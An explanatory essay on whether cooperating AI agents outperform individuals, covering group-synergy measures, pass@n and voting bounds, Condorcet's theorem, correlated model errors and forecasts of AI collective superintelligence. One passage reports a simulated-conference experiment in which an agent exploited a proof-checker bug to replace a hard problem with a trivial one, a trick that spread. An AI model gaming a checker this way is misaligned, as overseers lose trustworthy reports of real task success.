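# Can cooperating AI systems be smarter together than apart, and how do they compare with human groups?

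## What it means for a group to exceed the sum of its parts

A group has collective intelligence when its members solve problems better together than they would on their own. Social psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the 1890s. More recently, computer scientists have begun to do the same with AI systems, nearly all of them built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers can copy a trained program, merge what two versions of it have learned, and pass numbers from inside one directly to another, none of which is possible with people. This is the basis for the claim that AI systems can pool their intelligence more efficiently than people can, so that a group of them does what none could do separately. Testing that claim requires a definition of "more than the sum of its parts". Several are in use, and some are much easier to satisfy than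 others.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and its work and cost are usually measured in tokens too. Its weights are numbers set during training that store what it has learned. As it processes text, it computes other numbers, called its internal state, before it chooses any word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and keeping its own working text. Copies are agents that run the same model with the same weights. They can still give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each token partly at random.

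### Potential, process loss and process gain

A group's score means little unless it is compared with what the same people would have achieved separately, which *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) calls the group's potential. It gives the invented example of a team of four that pulls 105 kg when one person can pull 100 kg. The team outperforms the individual, but the result is unimpressive for four people. A group's potential depends on the task. When contributions add up, as in hauling or listing ideas, the potential is the sum of the solo efforts. When every member has to succeed, as with climbers on one rope, it is the weakest member's performance. When the group has to settle on one solution, it is the best solution that any member found alone. In that last case, if each member has a 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them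 solves it is 75% for two members and 87.5% for three, and after twenty, another member adds almost nothing.

The accounting goes back to the psychologist Ivan Steiner. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, tied what a group accomplishes to its task, its members' resources and motivation, and the way they coordinate. By 1972 he had an equation:

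actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Process loss is the potential a group wastes while working together. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck cite a 1954 experiment by the psychologist Torrance with three-man US Air Force crews, in which some crews failed to adopt the right solution even though one member had found it before the discussion. One crew in ten failed when that member was the pilot, who had the highest status, and a third failed when it was the gunner.

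Steiner's equation has no term for a group that does better than its potential. J. Richard Hackman, later a leading researcher on teams, was a doctoral student when Steiner wrote it on the board, and he thought it should end with "+ process gains". In 1975 he and a colleague, Morris, published a version with that term. Hackman (1983), in *A Normative Model of Work Team Effectiveness*, again pointed out the omission and added that synergy among members can be negative as well as positive. Yet Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don’t Work*, conceded that there was "no empirical justification for that extra term". In experiments, "nominal" groups, whose members work separately and never meet, usually do better than interacting groups when the experimenter combines their output. Hackman judged about four of the 33 real work groups his team had studied, from airline crews to prison guards, to be effective.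 Systematic research on gains started well after research on losses, according to *Synergetic effects in working teams*.

So research on human groups gives little reason to assume that interaction adds anything, but it does offer the right kind of test, which is to compare the group with the same members working apart.

### Four bars of rising difficulty

Psychologists also distinguish weak synergy, when a group does better than its average member, from strong synergy, when it does better than its best member. *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* traces this distinction to the researcher Larson. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* uses the same definition of strong synergy, but Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, also count groups that only match their best member. On standard tests, their teams of four different AI models scored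 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their best member. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, define collective intelligence as beating the best individual, and a social network of more than two million agents did not meet that standard.

For copies, these two bars are the same, because every copy given the same information has the same chance of being right on a given question. The main comparisons are then the majority vote and pass@n. The majority vote is the answer given most often by members who worked independently. Pass@n is the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is correct. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, then all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and pass@n on that question is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This amounts to choosing the best member for each question in hindsight. Pappu and colleagues apply the same idea to teams of different models and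 call it "At Least One Correct".

*MASTraceBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a group's apparent success can depend on the standard of comparison. It scored each agent's first proposal as well as the group's final answer. On a task of assembling a chain of evidence, three agents that debated scored 77.9 out of 100, against 74.0 for one agent, which is a success by the usual standard. But the final answer beat the best of the three first proposals in only 4.4% of cases and fell below it in 39.8%. Choosing well among the first proposals would have produced better results than the debate.

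A group can beat its average member, its best member, a majority vote of members working apart, or their pass@n, listed roughly from easiest to hardest. Only pass@n's position is certain, because for the same members with the same information it is never lower than any of the other three. The majority vote can score below even the average member.

### Three agents on easy and hard questions

Suppose three independent agents take a test of yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each agent gets the easy questions right 90% of the time and the hard ones right 20% of the time. The score on the hard questions is worse than chance because something in each question misleads the agents.

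| | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.550 |
| Majority vote of three | 0.972 | 0.104 | 0.538 |
| Pass@3 | 0.999 | 0.488 | 0.744 |

The vote is right when at least two of the three agents are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. That is 0.243 + 0.729 = 0.972 on an easy question and 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104 on a hard one. Voting amplifies the typical agent's tendency to be right or wrong. Accuracy rises by 7.2 points on the easy half, where there was little room to improve, and falls by 9.6 points on the hard half, where the occasional right answer is now outvoted. Overall accuracy drops from 0.550 to 0.538, even though voting uses three times as many tokens. With five agents it drops to 0.525, and with very many it approaches 0.5, because the group gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong.

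The average accuracy of 0.55 is not enough to show this. Three agents with a 55% chance on every question would score 0.575 by vote and 0.909 by pass@3. Both figures are too high for the mixed test, because when one agent gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard and the others will probably get it wrong too.

*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) shows that more votes help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, so accuracy on a mixture can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If 60% of the questions above were easy, the score would rise from 0.620 with one agent to 0.625 with three, then fall to 0.618 with five. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured the effect of added votes when a language model judged coding work against a checklist. On the 19.8% of items where a single judgement was right less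 than half the time, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. The exact zero follows from the method, since the same nine judgements sorted the items and supplied the votes. On the other items, accuracy rose towards 100%.

Agreement is weak evidence of truth. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out that repeated calls to a model may agree because the model reliably solves the question or because it reliably makes the same mistake.

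### Why no way of choosing beats pass@n

A better rule than voting would recover some of those outvoted answers. In the example, it could raise the score from 0.538 towards 0.744, but no higher. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this limit.

When n agents answer a question without communicating and a rule then picks one of their answers, the chosen answer can be right only if at least one agent answered correctly. Even then, the rule may pick a wrong answer. Its probability of success is therefore at most pass@n, the probability that at least one of the n answers is right. This limit holds for every question, so it also holds for the average over questions.

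The argument holds however the rule works. The rule may count votes, weight answers by the agents' stated confidence, take their full reasoning into account or use a much stronger model as judge. Always taking the first agent's answer is also such a rule, as is majority vote, so pass@n can never be lower than either. A rule reaches the bound only if it selects a right answer whenever one is present, which is possible with a verifier, such as a proof checker or a reliable test, but usually not without one.

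A group that scores above pass@n must therefore have produced correct answers that no selection from separate agents could have supplied. He and colleagues attribute these answers to what the members exchanged. But a group member usually writes more than an agent that answers once, and perhaps the extra tokens would have been enough for it to reach the answer alone. Their comparisons relevant to this possibility include one agent that answers four times in sequence, and groups in which each member rereads and corrects only its own text. The bound also doesn't apply to a model that reads several answers and writes a new one using parts of them, because this is not selection. Such a model can beat pass@n, but it does so by moving information between agents' work, which is a form of interaction.

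### The equal-budget ladder

Pass@n rises with n, so the comparison is only fair once the size of n is settled. A group of four that talks for three rounds may spend as much as ten agents that each answer once. He and colleagues therefore convert the group's cost into agents. If the group spends k tokens and an independent agent spends c on average, its budget is n = k/c. The resulting "equal-budget ladder" has three levels:

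- **Level 1:** the group is more accurate than one agent.
- **Level 2:** it is more accurate than the majority vote of n independent agents.
- **Level 3:** it is more accurate than their pass@n.

A group reaches a level only if a statistical test confirms that it meets that level and every lower one. This matters in cases like the example above, where beating the vote is easier than beating one agent.

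Suppose the three agents in the table talk to each other and their accuracy rises to 0.76. If they cost no more to run than three independent agents, their accuracy is just above pass@3, and they reach level 3 if there are enough questions to confirm such a small margin. If talking doubles their cost, the comparison is with pass@6, which is 0.869, and they reach only level 2. He and colleagues similarly divide every difference between two ways of organising a group into a part due to accuracy and a part due to cost.

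A group can reach level 3 only where pass@n leaves room for improvement. Pass@n can never exceed n times the accuracy of one agent, so if a lone agent is right 5% of the time, pass@n for four agents is at most 20%. Lone agents do this badly when the decisive facts are scattered among the members. If every agent sees the whole question and can usually answer it, pass@n gets close to 100% after a few agents, and the group has little room to do better. Consistent with this, existing discussion methods did no better than voting when everyone had the same information, while groups that shared scattered facts exceeded pass@n.

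On this ladder, each independent agent gets only the information that one group member had. When facts are scattered among members, a group that reaches level 3 has therefore pooled them well, but it may or may not beat a single agent that has all the facts from the start. The budget counts the tokens that agents write but not those they read, which favours methods in which many agents read long messages.

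*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a single number called collaboration gain, which is the group's performance divided by the best that one agent can achieve with the group's whole budget. A ratio above 1 means that collaboration has added something; otherwise, one agent could have used the resources as well or better. The lone agent can spend its budget on longer reasoning or repeated attempts, so the comparison controls for the extra thinking a group does. The ratio is hard to measure in practice because someone has to find the best way for one agent to use the budget.

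### Speed, cost and harder problems

Besides accuracy at a given budget, a group might improve speed or cost, and doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. Three agents that vote, all running at once, answer about as quickly as one but cost three times as much, and in the example they solve slightly fewer questions. A debate costs even more, and it is slower because each round has to wait for the one before.

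*MECoBench* (2026), a test of agents that act in simulated environments, scores success, efficiency and token use separately. It allows 60 steps in total, whether for one agent or for a pair with 30 steps each. Two agents acting at the same time can use up their steps in half the time a single agent would take, which would be a gain in speed even if they completed exactly the same tasks.

Using more tokens does not guarantee better work. The methods that Li and colleagues compared in *MASTraceBench* used roughly 2 to 10 times the tokens of a single agent. On the board game Gomoku, a form of peer review used the most, more than ten times as many as a single agent, and won 72% of its games against one. A debate won 80% with less than half the tokens of peer review. In *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Shared-State Collaboration in Resource-Constrained Visual Agents* (2026), small image-reading models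 working together used more tokens and were less accurate than one model answering in a single turn. Accounting for token use can also hide a gain in accuracy, or show an improvement when accuracy has not changed. In the experiments of He and colleagues, identical agents that organised themselves around a central reader gained 18 percentage points of accuracy, but they used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents and stayed at level 2. One of the trained groups in those experiments moved further above pass@n with no change in accuracy, because it used a third fewer tokens.

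Speed and ability are harder to separate when there is a limit on what one agent can do. If one agent has time to read a whole archive and can keep track of what it finds, ten agents that each read a tenth of it are only faster. If the deadline is too short, or the material exceeds a single context window and the agent cannot work through it in pieces, agents can solve the problem only by dividing the work.

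## Why machine minds might pool better than human minds

Long before anyone could test the idea with language models, writers listed reasons to expect AI groups to do better than human ones.

### The claim from 2005 to 2026

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that a million machines could "join together to become one and then become separate again". He added that humans call this falling in love, but manage it only fleetingly. He thought that perhaps the most important advantage of machines was that they could share knowledge faster than human language allows.

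Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered how copying might affect cooperation among whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic human brains closely enough to do people's jobs. He expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would accept deletion to further the group's aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

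Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, listed four ways in which digital minds might cooperate better than people: copying themselves, working together without conflict, communicating better and transferring skills. Sotala and Valpola (2012) noted that copies in earlier work mostly had no special way to share what they learned after the copying, and considered merging the minds themselves.

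The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about "collective superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The encyclopedia entry *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The intellects need not be artificial. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, adds that such a system improves when it gains members or organises them better, and is best at work that splits into parallel parts. Bostrom also expected digital minds to have well-aligned goals because they can be duplicated.

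Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) that engineers can train thousands of identical copies of a model, each on a different dataset, and then use averaging to share what the copies have learned.

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined a company run entirely by AIs that can do almost anything a person can. In his example, Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" continually sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn. Patel was 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

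*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, treats groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. By the report's standard, a superintelligence must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

### Five premises

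These texts rely on five premises between them, and each premise would remove a different limit on human groups.

| Premise | Human limit it would remove |
|---|---|
| Engineers can copy a mind, skills included | Experts are scarce and take decades to train |
| Copies can share goals | People have interests of their own, so groups have to supervise them |
| Machines can exchange more than words | Speech and reading are slow, and people misunderstand each other |
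| Copies can merge what each has learned | People can pass on knowledge only by teaching |
| Operators can add hardware | Brains can't grow, and firms can hire only people who exist |

Copying is the most secure of the five advantages. A model's weights are a file, and Genewein and colleagues note that a copy can include a system's accumulated memory as well as its code. Sotala contrasts this with a human worker, who needs two or three decades of upbringing and education. Patel adds that a firm could afford to educate one AI far more deeply than any employee, because it could spread the cost over thousands of copies. The firm could also copy whole teams that had worked well. These benefits depend on having an original worth copying, which Patel assumes.

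On shared goals, Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that everyone in a large group has a reason to leave the work to others, because each member's effort makes so little difference to the common benefit. Copies without self-interest would avoid both the free-riding and the work of policing it. Shulman describes how this might work with emulations. The operators save an emulation's state and test its loyalties exhaustively. They start copies from that saved state and delete each one before its experiences can change its values. Every task goes to a fresh copy with the motives that the operators tested.

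In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson identified three assumptions behind the general form of this argument: coordination can bring huge gains, shared values make it easier, and giving a group shared values requires little sacrifice. The last assumption looks the most doubtful, because deleting a copy also deletes what it learned on the job. Shulman allows for saving a new state once a copy has learned something useful, but that state may keep altered values along with the new knowledge.

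Copies of a language model start with the same dispositions because they have the same weights. But their behaviour also depends on their instructions and the text they are working with, which differ from copy to copy. Even agents with the same assignment can come into conflict over it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, while other agents denounced it, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. So the idea that copies will keep agreeing on goals is still a prediction.

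Machines can also send each other more than words, such as a model's internal state. Sotala expected copies to misunderstand each other less than people do because their concepts would be very similar. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". It is less clear that a group would reason better as a result. In a footnote, Patel raises the possibility that squeezing a thought into a few tokens may help, by forcing the sender to turn it into an actual insight.

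The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a related point in *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016). People can compute far more than they can communicate, so most of their conclusions stay inside their heads, and he thought this shaped human intelligence. In later work, which Genewein and colleagues summarise, he argued that this bottleneck forces people to build deep models of the world and of each other, which machines that can send everything may never need to do. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give AI models some of these abstractions anyway, though they are unsure whether that is enough.

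AI copies can merge what they learn during training, but merging afterwards is still mostly a prediction. A human student can't read a teacher's brain and has to learn from what the teacher says and does. Identical copies of a model can share learning more directly, as Hinton explains in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Each copy works out how its own data should change its weights, and then all of them adopt the average change. Developers routinely train large models in much this way. But the weights of today's models stay fixed after training, so what an agent learns at work usually survives only as text. No AI absorbs the lessons of a whole workforce, as the imagined mega-Sundar would. Genewein and colleagues also warn that an agent can't always learn to make decisions from a record of another agent's experience.

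Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, larger investments and more efficient algorithms. If that continued for a decade, then for every agent running today, operators could run more agents than there are people on Earth. The growth so far is real, though the estimate of its rate is rough. Another decade of such growth is an extrapolation, and concluding that a larger population of agents would be more intelligent requires a further assumption.

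### What more copies cannot supply

A chemist and a lawyer know more together than either does alone, but a second copy of a model with the same information adds no knowledge. In terms of pass@n, copying raises n, the number of attempts, but doesn't change p, each attempt's chance of success. If p is 1%, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a right answer, which is very useful if a verifier can find it. But if the question depends on a fact that the model never learned and can't work out, p is close to zero and a hundred copies are little better than one.

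Copies share blind spots for the same reason, so a copy that checks another's reasoning may accept a mistake it would have made itself.

Many limits also come from the task itself, and better workers or better communication can't remove them. The essay *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone because the job divides into pieces small enough for one person. No number of employees could program an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Copying partly addresses the last example, since a firm that already had an AI Einstein could copy it instead of hiring average physicists.

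Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, shows how quickly the indivisible part of a job comes to dominate. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel on n processors, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a job can be split among processors, ten processors finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast, and no number can reach ten times. But Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that the parallel part usually grows as people take on larger problems, so extra processors may allow more detailed work even when they can't finish the old job any sooner. Research also has serial parts, because even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for their experiments. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, one speaker criticises a standard model of research and growth for putting no hard limit on how much research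 can run in parallel.

It isn't always clear whether a limit lies in the task or in the workers. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported counting significant advances from four lists and finding that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, arguing that scientists can't absorb or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and a graphene researcher said the first experiments had been simple and the current ones were hard. The count comes from a forum comment and can't settle the matter. Machines' faster communication and merged learning would be the remedy if scientists are failing to keep up with each other, but would help much less if the remaining problems are simply harder.

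Human groups also benefit from specialisation, which identical copies lack at the start. Genewein and colleagues give the example that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every textbook available. They trace the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work, which gets around the limits of a single person, and to the diversity that comes from specialisation, which allows synergies that uniform groups can't achieve. Copies can easily work in parallel. But Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation in today's AI groups is "often superficial", as when a developer gives the same general-purpose model different prompts, and that the gains in efficiency often come from parallel work.

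Another objection is that machine groups would be powerful but not new. Sotala attributes it to a 2010 paper by Bach, who argued that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would increase the power of organisations without changing its nature. Sotala replied that organisations can add people but can't make them think faster, that they become less efficient as they grow, and that smaller interest groups tend to capture them. How far groups of AI agents avoid the last two problems is an empirical question.

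### Making the copies different

The usual reply to the objection that copies are all alike is that operators can give them different documents, tools, experience or training.

These changes don't all address the same objection. A copy that has read different files knows different facts, and in He and colleagues' experiments, the groups that exceeded pass@n did so by sharing scattered facts. Different tools can also provide information that the other copies lack. But copies that read different files may still misread them in the same way, and prompting a model to act as a chemist gives it no new knowledge of chemistry. Changing how a copy reasons, or giving it a skill the original lacked, often requires further training.

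Such training might be machines' largest advantage over people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI society could replay many lifetimes of experience to train one specialist and then run as many copies of it as it needs. Patel expects AI workers to specialise in skills and share most of their factual knowledge, because facts take up little room in a model. He notes that even a small model from a few years ago contains more information about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert knows.

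However, several of the premises work best when the copies are alike. Genewein and colleagues note that averaging weight changes is an option for uniform groups. Sotala's case for fewer misunderstandings depends on similar concepts, and Shulman's superorganisms rely on deletion to stop members' values from diverging as their experiences differ. Patel praises the efficiency of sending internal states to "an exact copy of you", but his firm also needs highly specialised copies, which are no longer exact. He suggests ways around this, such as written summaries and direct edits to the weights. These may work, but Hinton's argument about identical copies doesn't show that they will. The case for better pooling is therefore weaker than a list of separate advantages suggests, because a group may have to give up some of one advantage to get more of another.

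Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. But they call it "an open research question" how far copies of one language model, perhaps with different prompts or contexts, can achieve synergy and become more intelligent as a group. They propose studying which tasks allow a group to exceed every member, and whether the answer differs between a centrally directed group of similar agents and a market of different ones. They also propose studying when extra computing power is better used for more agents than for a larger model.

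## Combining independent answers

The simplest way to pool intelligence is to have each member of a group answer alone, then count the votes or average the estimates. Developers do this with language models by asking one model the same question many times, or several models once each. The benefit depends mostly on whether the members make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that each of n members answers correctly with probability p, independently of the rest. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

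P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. As the group grows, P(n) rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

| Group size | Majority right if members are right 60% of the time | Majority right if members are right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
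| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

This is because two new members can change a group's result only when the existing vote is as close as possible, so that one member holds the deciding vote. They correct a mistake if the deciding member is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They spoil a correct result with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p is above one half.

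With more than two possible answers, a group can vote for the right one even when most members are wrong. If 30% of agents solve an arithmetic problem and the rest scatter over many wrong numbers, the right answer still gets the most votes. It loses if 40% of the agents make the same tempting mistake.

### Why separate votes are not independent

Members who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists influences that voters share, such as witness reports, concepts and even noise or heat. If a convincing witness lies, most of the jury reaches the wrong verdict. Copies of a language model have far more in common than jurors do.

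One way to repair the theorem is to apply it to one set of circumstances at a time, such as cases where the witness lied. Within those cases, one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, so the votes are independent again. But each juror is also more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger jury does worse. For this reason, the entry rejects the conclusion that very large groups become infallible.

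Part of the theorem holds under a weaker condition. Larger groups still do at least as well on average as smaller ones if, for any given margin, members' accuracy is that far above 50% at least as often as it is that far below. The three agents in the earlier test of easy and hard questions broke this condition. Their chance of being right was 20%, or 30 points below 50%, on half the questions and was never 30 points above it, and voting lowered their score.

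### Effective team size

A short calculation shows how much shared errors cost. Suppose that each member's error has variance σ² and that any two members' errors correlate at r. The variance of the group's average error is then

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent members would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members that would be worth as much as the real group:

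effective team size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for survey samples in 1965. At r = 0.3, ten members count as 2.7 independent members, and a group of any size counts as at most 1/r, or 3.3.

| Members | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
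| No limit | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses a normal approximation to estimate voting accuracy from effective team size. By that approximation, a correlation of 0.3 between voters would cut the accuracy of Condorcet's 101 voters from 98% to about 64%, roughly that of three independent voters.

But r does not determine pass@n, which depends on how often every member fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate this rate. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two agents' errors. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 12.5% of questions. But all three could instead be wrong on 25% of questions, with a different agent the only one wrong on each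 of the other three quarters. Each agent would still be wrong half the time, and no two agents' errors would correlate.

### Two theorems about diversity

When members estimate a quantity, an exact identity links their disagreement to the group's error. The social scientist Scott Page named it the diversity prediction theorem:

(average estimate − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − average estimate)²

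The squared error of a crowd's average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. If the truth is 100 and two people guess 95 and 125, their average is 110, with a squared error of 100. Their own squared errors are 25 and 625, which average 325. Each guess is 15 away from the average, so the variance is 225, and 325 − 225 = 100.

Variance is never negative, so on this measure the average estimate is never worse than the typical member. This is weak synergy at most, because the average can still be worse than the best member. In the example, the better guesser missed by 5 and the average missed by 10. The identity also doesn't show that a group should seek more disagreement, because a wilder guess can raise the members' average error more than it raises the variance.

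In 2004 Lu Hong and Page published a bolder result, which they summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, varied teams of middling solvers beat more uniform teams of top performers. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes the model, in which possible solutions lie around a circle, each with a random value. A solver checks certain positions clockwise from the best solution so far and moves if one of them is better. Solvers differ in which positions they check. When one gets stuck, another takes over, and the group stops when nobody can improve the solution.

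The theorem assumes that no solver finds the best solution from every starting point, but that wherever the group gets stuck short of it, someone in the population can make progress. If the pool of candidates is large enough, a sufficiently large random group then outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals. This happens because a huge pool contains many duplicates of the single best solver. The group of best individuals consists entirely of these duplicates, which all get stuck in the same places, while the random group almost certainly includes someone who can continue. The theorem's assumptions therefore already contain much of its conclusion.

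The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and a misuse of mathematics. A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismisses her mathematical objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and argues that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. But it credits her discussion of how much the result depends on random selection. The theorem applies to groups drawn at random, so it guarantees nothing about a group chosen to look diverse.

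*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* reports that random groups search more widely than groups of experts when problems have many misleading dead ends and solvers can use many different methods. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier findings that diversity matters more for estimating quantities and ability matters more for hard technical problems. Hong and Page's solvers build on each other's work, so their theorem is weak support for counting separate answers. It is more useful as a warning about copies, because the losing group in the theorem is in effect made up of copies of one solver.

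### Human crowds

Human estimates often differ enough for averaging to work well. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a competition at a livestock fair. The median guess was within 1% of the truth.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) cites experiments in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped, though less than averaging the estimates of different people. The gain grew when people reconsidered the question from a different premise. Asking one model repeatedly resembles asking one person repeatedly, and giving its copies different instructions resembles having that person start from a different premise.

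Human crowds lose variety when their members see each other's answers. In a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, social influence made estimates converge without making the crowd more accurate. This convergence can mislead because the members' own estimates can still improve on average. According to the diversity identity, if the crowd's average estimate stays the same while the variance shrinks, the members' average squared error falls by the same amount. Later work found that the effect of social influence depends on who can see whose estimates.

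Larger human groups can also do worse than smaller ones even when their members have no contact. *The more the merrier?* reports that size may be a disadvantage on complex problems with low demonstrability, where people have trouble recognising a correct solution.

### How little copies add

Averaging helped much less in the closest AI counterpart to Galton's competition. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open models 529 questions that required rough numerical estimates, and collected 2.5 million answers from agents that had not communicated. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of the same model gave a median error reduction of 1.7% compared with a single copy, and 5.4% at most. If the copies' errors had been just as large but equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, averaging would have removed 74% to 79% of the error.

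On any given question, the copies' guesses varied almost independently around the model's usual answer. But that answer was itself wrong, and every copy shared its error. Across questions, the errors of two copies correlated at about 0.91, which made thirty copies equivalent to 1.1 independent agents.

Choosing tokens more randomly did not help. The copies' estimates became more than four times as spread out, but the group's error changed by about 1% at most. The models had up to 72 billion weights and answered with their extended reasoning modes switched off, so stronger reasoning models might do better.

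In the earlier *Ringelmann Effect* paper, the same two researchers allowed for a correlation that changes with the size of the team. They set r = c × n^(−β), which gives a law with two parameters:

effective team size = n / (1 + c(n − 1)n^(−β))

If β is zero, the correlation stays the same as agents are added, and the effective size can never exceed 1/c. If β is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as n^β/c, so each new agent adds less than the last. If β is one or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

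Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to 44 combinations of model, task and form of interaction, most with teams of up to 30 agents. The tasks were hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test, and arithmetic word problems with free-form answers. In every run, the agents answered alone before any of them revised. The values below are for the first answers of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, and the effective sizes are calculated from them.

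| Task | c | β | Effective size of 30 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.93 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.86 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.43 | 0.25 | 4.7 | None |

In runs where agents later revised their answers, the law, fitted to teams of two, three and five, predicted the effective size of teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5%. For two other model families, the average error was at most 12%.

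However, these sizes measure how varied the answers are, so copies that all give the right answer also count as one agent. Wrong answers can inflate the sizes, as they did on the arithmetic problems, where copies produced many different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured how closely agents matched in which questions they got right and wrong, they found a ceiling on the arithmetic problems too.

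On the multiple-choice questions, mixing three model families lowered the value of c measured after debate from 0.85 to 0.54, which raised the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9. β stayed close to zero, so there was still a ceiling, although the abstract describes such mixing as an escape from it. A larger Qwen model had a lower ceiling than the small one on all three tasks.

### Models from different companies

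Models from different companies share fewer mistakes than copies of the same model do, but they still share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

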